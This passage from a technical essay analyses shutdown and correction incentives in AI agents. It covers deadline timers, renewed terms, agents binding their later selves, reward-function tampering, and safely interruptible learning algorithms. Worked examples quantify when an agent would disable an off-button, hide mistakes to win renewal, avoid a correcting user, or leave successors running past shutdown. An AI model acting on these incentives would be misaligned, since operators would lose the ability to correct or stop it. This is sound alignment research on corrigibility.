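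Dalrymple replied that the proof assumes a policy that is certain to shut the agent down, in which case a guard adds nothing. For real switches, he suggested demanding no more reliability than the hardware can deliver, which means choosing a multiplier C′ small enough that 1/C′ stays above the chance of a fault. The table shows the effect for the laundry robot.

| C′ | Penalty | Guaranteed chance of shutdown, perfect switch | Expected penalty, 0.1% fault |
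|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 90% | 6 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 99% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 600,000 | 99.9% | 600 |

With C′ = 1,000, the expected penalty equals the most the robot could earn in a perfect run, so it might spend the whole run building a guard. With C′ = 10, a guard is worth at most 6, and Dalrymple guessed that the robot would lose more by building one than it would save.

The critic answered that this assumes building a guard takes a lot of effort. An agent that has almost certainly finished its task and has half its time left has no better use for that time, so it will pursue even a tiny improvement. Dalrymple agreed that satisficing would probably help. He also suggested that the agent, after reaching the highest score it can, could choose the plan that uses the least energy. These remedies address the effort spent on tiny gains, but neither has a proof like the one for the timer.

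Another objection was that an agent might spend its time after the deadline looking for a way to change its past rewards. Under the timer, the robot could gain at most 600 by changing the past but would lose 60,000 by staying on to try.

### Successors without a deadline

The timer penalises the agent for running past the limit, but it doesn't penalise anything the agent has built. Suppose the laundry robot can write a helper program that earns it 20 extra units during its 10 minutes, and giving the helper a deadline would take 1 unit of effort. The robot leaves the deadline out to save that effort, so the helper keeps running after the robot has shut down, even though the robot gains nothing from the helper's later activity.

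A supporter of the timer can point out that an agent whose objective has no end has a reason to build long-lasting successors, because its objective counts what they achieve. An agent with a timer builds one only if that is the easier way to do its task. This makes a successor less likely, but an agent that writes many programs could still leave some of them running.

The designer could extend the penalty to any successor still running at the limit. A successor with no time limit would then expose the agent to the penalty, especially if it was hard to switch off. But the designer would need a reliable way to recognise successors, as with Thornley's neutral agents. A critic of Thornley's later work described an agent that secretly builds a successor with no shutdown button.

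### Trade with longer-lived agents

Other agents can give an agent with a deadline a positive reason to affect the distant future. Suppose a company's long-lived purchasing agent offers the laundry robot help worth 20 units now, in return for a program that will gather resources for the company for years. If writing the program takes 5 units of effort, the robot gains 15 by accepting. The robot doesn't count anything the program does after the 10 minutes, but it still has reason to write the program because the purchasing agent values those later effects.

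Dalrymple accepted this objection and listed trade among the timer's limitations. The timer doesn't create long-term incentives, but it can't remove those that come from the environment.

The partner need not be long-lived. Suppose each agent runs for 100 steps and a new one starts every 50. Each older agent could give a younger one control of some resource in return for immediate help, and the younger agent could later make the same trade with its successor. The resource could grow over thousands of steps, even though no agent's objective covers more than 100.

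The deadline limits what the agent can sell. It has to receive its payment before the deadline, and it has no reason to keep a promise that falls due afterwards. A careful partner would therefore buy only what the agent can deliver before the deadline, such as a program that is already running.

*IID vs Myopia* raises a related concern that a single short-sighted agent might cooperate with itself across time. At each decision, it could give up a little of that decision's reward to benefit its other decisions, in exchange for similar treatment when it makes those. The agent would then act as if it were planning for the whole run. This could happen without communication if the agent predicts, at each decision, how it will make the others. To keep the agent short-sighted, the essay excludes decision theories that would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better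 by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

Imitating people can also lead an agent to pursue long-term aims. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that counts only its present reward, which it earns by imitating a person. The agent would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. But people plan years ahead, so an agent that accurately imitated someone accumulating money or influence would accumulate them too.

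### Renewed deadlines

Operators may want to renew an agent when its first term ends. If the agent's objective counts rewards from later terms and it expects to be renewed, it still has rewards at stake after the deadline.

Suppose the agent in the button example works in 100-step terms, and after each term the operator renews it with a probability of 90% if it is still running. If the button is permanently disabled, the agent expects 100 units from the present term and 900 from later ones. The table compares this agent with one whose objective covers only the present term, again assuming a 1% chance of a press after each step.

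| Steps left in the term | Stake, present term only | Gain from resisting, present term only | Stake, later terms included | Gain from resisting, later terms included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 36.6 | 1,000 | 905 |
| 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 950 | 859 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 910 | 823 |

With 10 steps left, the agent that counts later terms would still give up over 800 units to disable the button. Its stake falls slightly during each term and returns to 1,000 when the operator renews the term. The agent also has a reason to influence the renewal, because raising its probability from 90% to 95% is worth 50 units. The agent might do this by working better or by hiding its mistakes.

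An agent may come to expect renewal simply because it has always been renewed. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI, an idealised learning agent, survives longer, its estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero, even if the true chance is higher. Similarly, an agent that learned about renewal only from its own past would have seen every earlier term followed by another.

Adding up rewards across terms can be harmless. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* considers tasks made up of separate episodes, each of which begins in a state drawn at random from the same distribution. Because nothing the agent does in one episode affects the next, a program that does better in individual episodes also does better overall, and the agent can treat each episode as a separate problem. If pressing the button ends all later episodes too, that no longer holds, and disabling the button in one episode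 protects the rewards in all of them.

When each term is scored separately, the stake shrinks to nothing by the end of each term and returns to its full size at the start of the next. An agent with 100-step terms would therefore have reason to give up 5 units to disable the button at the start of any term if the button still worked. With 20-step terms, disabling the button would never gain the agent more than 1.8 units. An operator could get 10,000 steps of work from 500 such terms, with the agent shutting down after each one unless someone chose to renew it. The operator could also shorten the terms as the agent became more capable.

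For a deadline to remove an agent's reason to act beyond it, training must not credit an action in one term with rewards from the next. Otherwise the agent may learn to pursue rewards in later terms, even though its designer scores each term separately.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes techniques that could serve a similar purpose. One is a "seamless transition" from one reward function to another, in which the agent acts as if it doesn't expect the change. An agent moved from term to term this way would not prepare for the next one. Another is "effective disbelief", in which the agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. If that event were renewal, the agent would act as though every term were its last, whatever it had learned from earlier terms.

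## Why some agents change their plans and try to bind their later selves

An operator who keeps renewing an agent can turn a fixed deadline into a much longer horizon. An agent with a rolling horizon may want the opposite change, to a fixed deadline, because the rewards it counts today differ from those its later selves will count. A later self is the same agent at a later step, with the objective it has then. If these objectives conflict, the agent may abandon its earlier plans or try to stop its later selves from abandoning its current ones.

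### When an agent keeps to its plan

An agent is time-consistent if, without new information, it never wants to depart from an earlier plan. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when this holds for a person planning their spending over time. He let the weight on each date depend on its distance from the present, and showed that the person keeps to the plan only if the weights are geometric.

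Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide money between 1957 and 1958 compares the weights they give those two years. When 1957 arrives, both years are closer, and the person will confirm the earlier decision only if the ratio between the two weights has not changed. Only geometric weights keep the ratio between neighbouring dates the same at every distance.

A weight can also depend on the date itself. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on 26 September. If he cares about that day because it is near, its weight changes as it approaches, but if he cares about it because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same. A fixed deadline attaches weights to dates, so Strotz's result doesn't rule out time-consistency for an agent with one. A rolling horizon attaches weights to distances from the present and isn't geometric, so an agent with one can't be time-consistent.

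Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to weights that depend on both date and distance. In the notation d(k, t), for the weight that an agent at step k puts on a reward at step t, their theorem states that the agent is time-consistent exactly when every step k has some number α_k (alpha) for which

d(k, t) = α_k·d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent's later weights have to be its first weights multiplied by a factor α_k. This factor is always positive, because no weight is negative and at least one later reward still counts.

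It is easy to prove that rescaled weights make an agent consistent.

1. Let R(t) be the expected reward at step t under some plan. At step k, the agent values the rest of the plan at d(k, k)·R(k) + d(k, k+1)·R(k+1) + …
2. Replacing each weight d(k, t) with α_k·d(1, t) turns this sum into α_k times the value that the agent's first weights give to the same rewards.
3. Multiplying the value of every plan by the same positive number doesn't change which plan has the highest value. The best plan from step k onwards is therefore the same under both sets of weights.
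4. The agent's original plan already included the best way to continue from step k by its first weights, since otherwise the agent could have improved the plan by swapping in a better continuation. At step k, it therefore has no reason to depart from the plan.

Lattimore and Hutter prove the converse by giving the agent a choice between a reward at an earlier step and another at a later one. If the ratio between the weights it gives those two steps changes as the agent runs, some pair of rewards will make it reverse its choice.

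The theorem gives a simple test for any set of weights. The table applies it to four sets, including hyperbolic weights, d(k, t) = 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), where a larger κ (kappa) makes the agent more short-sighted. In the table, the deadline is at step 3, the window is 3 steps long, γ is 0.9 and κ is 1.

| Weighting | Weights at step 1 on steps 2, 3 and 4 | Weights at step 2 on the same steps | Factor between them | Time-consistent? |
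|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 throughout | Yes |
| Rolling horizon | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, none possible | No |
| Geometric | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1.11 throughout | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.33 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 | No |

An agent keeps to its plan if the passage of time multiplies the weights of all remaining rewards by the same factor. A rolling horizon breaks this condition because a reward beyond the horizon has weight 0 and later gets weight 1, and no factor can turn 0 into 1. Hyperbolic weights break it because the factor is larger for near rewards than for distant ones, so rewards gain importance faster as they approach.

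Economists use hyperbolic weights to explain why many people reverse their preference as two payments get closer. These people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow. With κ = 0.2 per day, the later payment is at first worth 15.3 and the earlier one 14.3. After 30 days, the earlier payment is worth 100 and the later one only 91.7. A geometric discounter would make the same choice both times, waiting for the 110 dollars if its daily γ is above 0.909 and taking the 100 dollars if γ is lower.

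### Postponing a reward for ever

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. Their agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is worth t/(t + 1) at step t, so it grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. The agent has a two-step window, which means it counts only rewards from the present step and the next.

At step 1, the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and decides to wait. It plans to collect the 2/3 at step 2, but by then its window includes step 3, where the reward is 3/4, so it waits again. The next reward is larger at every later step too, so the agent never collects anything, even though by step 100 waiting adds less than 0.0001 to the reward.

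A geometric discounter with γ = 0.95 also waits at first. Seen from step 1, the reward is worth 0.5 at step 1, 0.633 at step 2, 0.677 at step 3, 0.686 at step 4 and 0.679 at step 5. The agent plans to collect it at step 4 and does so. An agent with a deadline at step 100 waits until then and collects 0.99. Hutter points out that moving such a deadline further away makes the agent wait longer, and that an agent with no deadline and no discounting would wait for ever. An agent that never changes its mind can therefore also postpone endlessly if its horizon is unlimited and it weights all steps equally.

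A chance of interruption can stop the two-step agent from postponing its reward for ever. Suppose that, as in the button example, the operator has a 1% chance of switching it off after each step. Waiting then gives the agent a 99% chance of the larger reward. Up to step 8 this is better than collecting immediately, at step 9 it is equally good, and from step 10 onwards it is worse, so the agent collects its reward by step 10 if it is still running. However, if it could disable the button at step 1 by giving up less than 0.007 units, it would do so. It would then postpone its reward for ever, which would leave it worse off.

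Such extreme cases may be uncommon. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare among game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth. They suggest that most strategic games don't have rewards that keep improving in this way.

### Planners that predict their later selves

The two-step agent is a naive planner: it plans as if its later selves will share its present objective. At each step it expects to collect the reward at the next step, and it never learns from its mistakes. Strotz calls a person who fails to recognise their own inconsistency a spendthrift, because such a person keeps planning to save but putting it off.

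A sophisticated planner predicts how its later selves' objectives will differ and plans around the differences. Strotz calls this the strategy of consistent planning. The agent looks for the best plan among those it will carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat the problem as a game with one player for each step. Each player chooses the action at its step and scores the whole run by the agent's weights at that step.

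One of their examples shows the difference. At step 1, the agent's weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 2. It can end the task immediately by taking a reward of 4, which is worth 2 × 4 = 8. Otherwise it takes 1 now and chooses again at step 2, where it can take either 3, or 1 followed by 3 at step 3. By its step 1 weights, continuing to step 3 is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 in total, and taking 3 at step 2 is worth 2 + 3 = 5.

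At step 2, the agent's weights on steps 2 and 3 have become 3 and 1. The impatient route is now worth 9 and the patient one 6, so the agent will take the 3. A naive planner turns down the immediate 4 because it expects a value of 9, and ends up with 5. A sophisticated planner foresees this and takes the 4, for a value of 8. It would give up as much as 1 to bind its later self to the patient route, because that route would give it 9. The naive planner wouldn't give up anything, because it sees no need to bind its later self.

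Prediction also stops the agent from postponing its reward forever, but it doesn't determine when the agent will collect it. The two-step agent has two stable patterns of behaviour, which game theorists call subgame-perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no later self can better achieve its own objective by changing only its own action.

- The agent collects at any odd step and waits at any even step. At step 1, it knows that its next self would wait, so waiting would bring nothing within its two-step window. It therefore collects 1/2.
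- The agent collects at any even step and waits at any odd step. At step 1, it knows that its next self will collect 2/3, so it waits. At step 2, it knows that its next self would wait, so it collects.

The agent at step 1 moves first and prefers the pattern that yields 2/3. In more complicated problems, different equilibria can be better for different selves, and Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little work on how the selves would settle on one. They consider this another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

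Strotz argued that, in continuous time, a sophisticated planner behaves like a geometric discounter whose rate is the rate at which the planner's true weights fall at the present moment. This doesn't hold in general for agents that act in steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some sophisticated planners make choices that no planner with one fixed set of weights would make.

### Nearly consistent weights

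Small inconsistencies are hard to avoid because computers round numbers and planners often cut off geometric weights after a certain number of steps to save computation. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the damage these inconsistencies can do when each reward lies between 0 and 1.

They measure the damage as regret, which is the value the agent loses, by its first weights, because its later selves depart from its first plan. To compare the weights at steps j and k, they add up the absolute differences between the two sets over all the steps that lie ahead of both. Call this distance D(j, k). Let n be the first step at which the rest of the original plan is worth no more than some small amount ε. The regret is then at most

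ε + D(1, n) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(n − 1, n).

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 ignores everything more than 200 steps ahead. Each new step that enters its window as it moves forward has a tiny weight, so its regret can't exceed about 0.0014, while the most it could earn over the window is about 20. If the agent looks only 20 steps ahead, the limit rises to 9.2 out of a possible 12.8, which guarantees little. For the two-step agent, the formula gives a limit of 4, although that agent could lose at most 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the regret nearly reaches the limit, so a much stronger limit could not hold for all environments.

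The theorem limits how much reward the agent loses, but a small loss for the agent may have a large effect on an operator. In the button example, if disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by 5, an agent that gains 4.99 from resisting leaves it alone, and one that gains 5.01 disables it. A rounding error could therefore change the agent's choice. If it led the agent to disable the button, the agent would lose almost nothing by its own objective, but the operator could no longer switch it off.

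### Consistent and inconsistent agents in Atari games

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) tested whether consistency improves learning agents' performance. They trained agents with hyperbolic weights (κ = 0.05) on 50 Atari games. Each agent learned to predict its rewards under ten geometric discount factors, then combined the predictions to approximate hyperbolic weights.

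The inconsistent agent used the same combination at every step, as if each step were the first. The consistent agent adjusted the combination as the game went on, so that it kept the weights it had at the start. Its designers had in effect bound it to its first objective. The consistent agent needed the elapsed time to make this adjustment, so the researchers trained a second inconsistent agent that also received the time. Two further baselines used geometric discounting and didn't receive the time.

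| Compared with | Games in which the consistent agent scored higher | Mean improvement | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent agent | 39 of 50 | 39.9% | 18.1% |
| Inconsistent agent that receives the time | 33 of 50 | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Geometric agent, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | – | 51.3% |
| Agent with ten discount factors that acts on the largest | 36 of 50 | – | 17.0% |

Giving the inconsistent agent access to the time removed more than half of the consistent agent's average advantage. The remaining advantage is better evidence that consistency helps, but it comes from only three training runs per game, each shorter than usual for these games.

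The agents' scores were also ordinary game scores, with a cap on the size of each reward, not totals weighted by the hyperbolic objective. A consistent agent with hyperbolic weights becomes more patient as a game goes on, which could raise its score even if consistency itself had no benefit. The agent that always acted on the largest discount factor was patient from the start and still scored lower in most games, but it had no access to the current time, so the comparison doesn't show whether consistency or growing patience explains the higher scores. In either case, the results give designers a reason to bind hyperbolic agents to improve performance, and binding changes how much those agents have to lose from interruption.

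### Binding a rolling horizon

An agent binds its later selves by forcing them to follow its present objective or plan. An agent with a rolling horizon has a reason to do this whenever its later selves would give up rewards within its current horizon to gain rewards beyond it.

Suppose an agent with a 50-step window will be able at step 31 to trade 10 units of reward for 30 units at step 60. By then its window will cover steps 31 to 80, so it will make the trade. At step 1, however, its window ends at step 50, so it counts the loss of 10 but not the gain of 30. If nothing else will interrupt it, the agent would give up as much as 10 units at step 1 to make its later self refuse the trade.

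The off switch can cause the same kind of conflict. Suppose the operator presses the button with a probability of 1% after each step, disabling it reduces the agent's reward by 5 units, and the agent can't reach it until step 40. At step 40, the agent's 50-step window makes disabling the button worth 10.5 units, more than the 5 it loses, so it will disable the button. But the agent's window at step 1 includes only 11 of those 50 steps, over which disabling the button is worth 0.53 units. At step 1, the agent therefore sees its later decision as a net loss of about 4.5 units. Allowing for the chance that the operator will already have stopped it by step 40, the agent would give up to about 3 units at step 1 to prevent its later self from disabling the button.

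If the agent binds its later selves to the weights it has at step 1, it will have a fixed deadline and count rewards only up to step 50. Its stake will then shrink by one unit at each step instead of staying at 50. If it first gets the chance to bind itself at step 200, the deadline will be step 249, so an operator who doesn't know when the agent bound itself won't know when its objective ends.

This change can help the operator if the agent can't reach the button at first. A bound agent has reason to give up 5 units to disable the button only up to step 17, when 34 steps remain, while an unbound agent would do so at any step.

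The operator may also lose a useful agent. If they chose a rolling horizon because they needed the agent for 10,000 steps, it would no longer have any reason to work, or to avoid causing harm, after step 50. A one-step window avoids this problem, because an agent that counts only its present reward has no reason to bind its later selves.

### Binding hyperbolic weights

Binding instead makes a hyperbolic discounter's stake grow, because hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then level off. Moghimi and colleagues give the example of weights 1/(1 + t), where delaying a reward by one step halves its weight at the beginning but reduces it by only an eleventh nine steps later. A bound agent moves along this curve to the flatter part, where it is more patient, while an unbound agent is always at the steep beginning.

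The weights 1/(1 + t)² make the effect easy to calculate, because they add up to a finite total. Lattimore and Hutter mention weights of this kind as a substitute for 1/(1 + t), whose total is infinite. Suppose an agent binds itself at age 0, and let its age be the number of steps since then. At age a, the weight on the present step is 1/(1 + a)², and the weight on all the steps that remain, measured relative to the present one, is

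(1 + a)²·(1/(1 + a)² + 1/(2 + a)² + 1/(3 + a)² + …).

This ratio is 1.6 at age 0, 10.5 at age 9 and 100.5 at age 99. For a steady reward of 1 per step, it is the agent's stake in units of present reward. The weights shrink as the agent ages, but so does the weight on anything it gives up now, so the ratio determines what it would sacrifice.

The table compares this agent with one that has a 50-step window, again with a 1% chance of a press after each step.

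| Agent | Stake at age 0 | Age 9 | Age 99 | Gain from resisting at age 0 | Age 9 | Age 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-step window, unbound | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 50-step window, bound at age 0 | 50 | 41 | 0 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, unbound | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Hyperbolic, bound at age 0 | 1.6 | 10.5 | 100.5 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 59.7 |

At first, a bound hyperbolic agent won't give up 5 units to disable the button. From age 17 onwards, the gain from resisting exceeds 5, but the agent does even better by waiting until age 33. Until then, its weights are falling so fast that it gains more from delaying the loss of 5 than it loses from the risk of a press.

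An unbound hyperbolic agent that plans naively makes the same plan at age 0, intending to disable the button 33 steps later. At age 1, it measures its discount weights from its new age, so it again intends to disable the button 33 steps later. It never does so, because when the time comes the loss of 5 is immediate and most of the benefit is distant. Strotz calls this habit of putting off unpleasant tasks the "mañana effect". Here it protects the operator, who would lose that protection if the agent could bind itself.

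In this example, the agent has only a weak reason to bind its later self. At age 0, it gives so little weight to age 33 that making sure it disables the button then is worth only about 0.005 units. It would bind itself for that purpose only if it lost almost nothing by doing so. Other opportunities might make binding more valuable, and once the agent had bound its objective for any reason, its stake would grow in the same way.

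Designers might also fix the weights to dates from the beginning. With weights of 1/(1 + t)², this produces the quadratic discounting that Hutter recommends, partly because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. It also gives an agent that earns reward by running a growing reason to resist interruption. The consistent agent in the Atari experiments has a milder form of this tendency, because its approximation of hyperbolic weights eventually behaves like a single geometric discount factor, which limits how large its stake in continuing to run can become.

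### Protecting the present objective

The incentive to bind later selves is related to a more general argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expects almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design, to protect their utility functions from modification "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can predict that it would make fewer if its goal changed, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

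Omohundro's conclusion has different implications for consistent and inconsistent agents. An agent with a deadline or geometric weights protects its objective by leaving its program as it is. A rolling-horizon agent's program contains a rule, such as "count the next 50 steps", that changes the weights at every step. Keeping today's weights requires rewriting that rule, so an agent that wants to protect its present objective has a reason to rewrite it if it can. Someone who inspected the program and found the original rule intact would know that the agent hadn't bound itself in this way.

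Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions. Blackmail might create such a case. If an agent can visibly change its objective so that giving in to blackmail would be terrible for it, a blackmailer has less reason to try. The change may then serve the agent's original objective better than keeping that objective would have. An agent can therefore have a reason to bind its later selves to an objective it doesn't have now, if others will respond to the change.

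### What binding requires

A naive planner does not foresee that its discount weights will change, so it sees no reason to bind itself. The sophisticated planner in Lattimore and Hutter's analysis knows exactly how its weights will change at every future step, which is a strong assumption for an agent that learned its objective through training.

The agent also needs a way to bind its later self, such as editing its program, locking resources away or building a successor with its present weights. Strotz's human examples include savings plans with low returns, such as insurance policies and Christmas clubs. He chose to receive his own annual salary over twelve months, although taking it over nine would have earned him interest.

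An agent that foresees the conflict but can't bind itself may use up resources early. Strotz compares a person's successive selves to a family of brothers, in which the oldest controls the income from an estate and the next oldest takes over when he dies. If the brother in charge can't tie up the money in a trust, he can spend more on his favourites while he controls it. Similarly, suppose the agent with a 50-step window could use up the 10 units at step 1 for a reward of only 4, before its later self gives them up for a reward at step 60. Taking the 4 immediately is better by its present weights, although both its present and later selves would have valued a better use of the 10 units.

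Strotz thinks people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so prefer to keep their options open. This reason applies to an agent that can only bind itself to a fixed plan, since it couldn't respond to anything it learned later. The reason is weaker for an agent that can bind its objective, because its later selves could still change their actions when they learned something new, though they would judge those actions by the weights the agent has now.

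Whether an agent binds its plan or its objective also affects who will want to undo the binding. If it binds only its plan, its later selves will have different objectives and may try to escape, as Strotz expects of people who bind themselves. His paper opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which the hero asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. If the agent binds its objective, its later selves will agree with the binding, and any attempt to undo it will come from outside.

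A bound agent has a reason to resist an operator who tries to restore its rolling window, because doing so would change its objective. Suppose the agent has 40 steps left and still expects a chance to give up 10 units for a reward after its deadline. With its rolling window restored, it would accept the offer and, by its present objective, lose 10 units. It would therefore give up as much as 10 units to keep the binding, compared with 40 to avoid an immediate shutdown. Once the chance has passed, it no longer has this reason. A bound hyperbolic agent could have more reason to keep its binding as it grows older, because unbinding would make it short-sighted again when most of the weight in its objective lies in the future.

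## Planners that foresee a change of objective and planners that ignore it

An agent's objective can change because its horizon moves forward or because an operator corrects it. In both cases the agent will later pursue something it doesn't value now, so the distinction between naive and sophisticated planners also applies to corrections. A naive planner has no reason to avoid an operator who is about to correct it, because it ignores future changes to its objective. A sophisticated planner foresees the correction and may try to prevent it.

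The agent with a two-step window lost its reward because it planned naively, ignoring the coming change in its objective. When an operator makes the change, this naivety can be useful, and some designers try to build it in.

### Scoring the future by the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose reward function can change while they run. A user may update it, and the agent may be able to edit it. Write R_k for the reward function in place at step k, s(t) for the state of the world at step t, and m for the last step of the episode. At step k, a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive:

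R_{k+1}(s(k+1)) + R_{k+2}(s(k+2)) + … + R_m(s(m)).

This agent can raise its total by installing a more generous reward function. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent instead maximises

R_k(s(k+1)) + R_k(s(k+2)) + … + R_k(s(m)).

One kind of planner foresees changes to its objective but scores the whole simulated future by the objective it has now, so a more generous objective later would not raise the score. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

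The formula does not specify what the agent expects its later selves to do. If the user updates the function at the next step, the agent will switch to the new one and may undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering if it takes this into account when it plans, where TI stands for time inconsistency. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its present function.

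### Rocks and diamonds

The paper illustrates the difference with a small gridworld, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, the reward is

(weight on diamonds × diamonds in the goal area) + (weight on rocks × rocks in the goal area).

Each weight is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial weights favour rocks. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects the weights to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other tiles let the agent flip the weights itself. The table shows what an optimal agent of each type does.

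| Agent | User and weights | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Sets both weights to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, foresees changes | Avoids the user and leaves the weights alone | Rocks |
| Current reward function, ignores changes | Doesn't avoid the user and leaves the weights alone | Diamonds |

An example with invented numbers shows why the last two agents differ. Suppose the agent starts with a reward of +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The shortest route to the goal area passes the user and leaves 15 steps in which one object counts. A detour around the user takes two steps longer and leaves 13.

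The agent that ignores changes expects to push a rock whichever way it goes, so it scores the short route at 15 and the detour at 13, and takes the short route. The user then corrects the weights, and the agent pushes a diamond instead. The agent that foresees changes predicts that it would push the diamond if it took the short route, which its present weights score at −15, so it takes the detour and gets 13.

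Measured by its present weights, correction lowers this agent's total from 15 to −15, a loss of 30. Shutdown before it moved anything would lower the total to 0, a loss of 15. Correction is therefore twice as bad for the agent as shutdown, because after correction it would work against its present objective.

An agent that ignores changes doesn't seek correction either. If the user stood two steps off the shortest route, the agent would walk past and gather rocks. It would also walk over a tile on its route that accidentally flipped a correct weight. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it.

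### What the result assumes

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to find out which incentives an agent can have. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first can affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward it counts. For the agent that foresees changes, one such chain runs from its present action to the next reward function, then to its next action, a later state and a reward. This chain is broken for the agent that ignores changes, because it plans as if the next reward function had no effect on its next action. The diagrams can rule out an incentive, but they can't show that one exists.

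The result depends on three assumptions about the reward function.

- It is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise an agent that foresees changes may alter its reward function to learn something from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores changes doesn't have this reason, because it plans as if it will never observe the later functions.
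- It scores only the state of the world, and not the reward functions that the agent may have later. Suppose that the present function subtracted 20 for any later change to itself. In the example above, the short route would then be worth −5 even to the agent that ignores changes, so it would take the detour and avoid the user.

If all three assumptions hold, an agent that foresees changes to its reward function can have no reason to influence that function except to preserve it. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence it at all, and this result requires only the first and third assumptions. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and suggest using them to judge each case.

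### Preparing for an update without resisting it

An agent that ignores a future update to its objective can't prepare for it. For example, one that expected to gather diamonds later might avoid burying them under rocks now. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that allow such preparation.

In direct learning, the agent's objective is whatever the user intends, and it treats the user's updates as evidence about that intention. In the gridworld, it visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to gather. However, it may seek this information by unwelcome means, such as forceful interrogation, and it disregards any update it judges uninformative. If its designers gave it a poor model of how users express what they want, it could disregard a correct update.

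The other design uses the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Suppose that policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts it would have received the weights for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its actual behavior can't change that hypothetical outcome, so it has no incentive to manipulate the user. But it may disregard a real update if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

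Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either design with an agent that ignores changes to the learning process itself. The agent could then prepare for ordinary updates, and if the learning went wrong, the user could replace the learning process with a fixed reward function without the agent resisting.

### Q-learning and SARSA under interruption

Orseau and Armstrong apply the same idea to interruptions. They want a learning agent to be safely interruptible, which means its choices should approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The warehouse robot, for example, should learn to fetch boxes from outside even though the operator keeps stopping it in the rain.

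Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. After an action that earns r and leads to a new state, they move its entry towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ·(value of the best action in the new state)
- SARSA: r + γ·(value of the action that the agent actually takes next)

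An interruption forces the agent's next action. SARSA's target uses the value of that forced action, so the agent learns to assign lower values to states that lead to interruptions. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best available action, even if the operator prevented the agent from taking it. The Q-learner therefore resembles a naive planner, since it values each state as if it will be free to choose all its later actions.

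Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total. It can also go to a second state and earn 1 per step, which is worth 2 if it is never interrupted. But in the second state, the operator interrupts it half the time and forces an action that earns nothing. From there, the agent can expect 2 if it is free to act and at most 1 if it isn't, or at most 1.5 on average, so going there is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account stays where it is, while a safely interruptible agent goes to the second state.

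"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary SARSA isn't. SARSA becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses the action the agent's own policy would have picked instead of the one the operator imposed.

The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, which it can't do if every interruption succeeds. Pressing the interrupt button therefore works only with a probability that rises towards one. The proofs hold if, for example, this probability is 1 − 1/log(t) at step t. With natural logarithms, a press would fail about one time in seven at step 1,000 and one time in fourteen at step 1,000,000. An operator who needs the button to work from the first day can't rely on this guarantee.

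Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. If an operator stops an agent at 2 am every night, the agent should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it shouldn't try to prevent the interruption. An agent that assumes nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare.

### Which algorithms disable the switch

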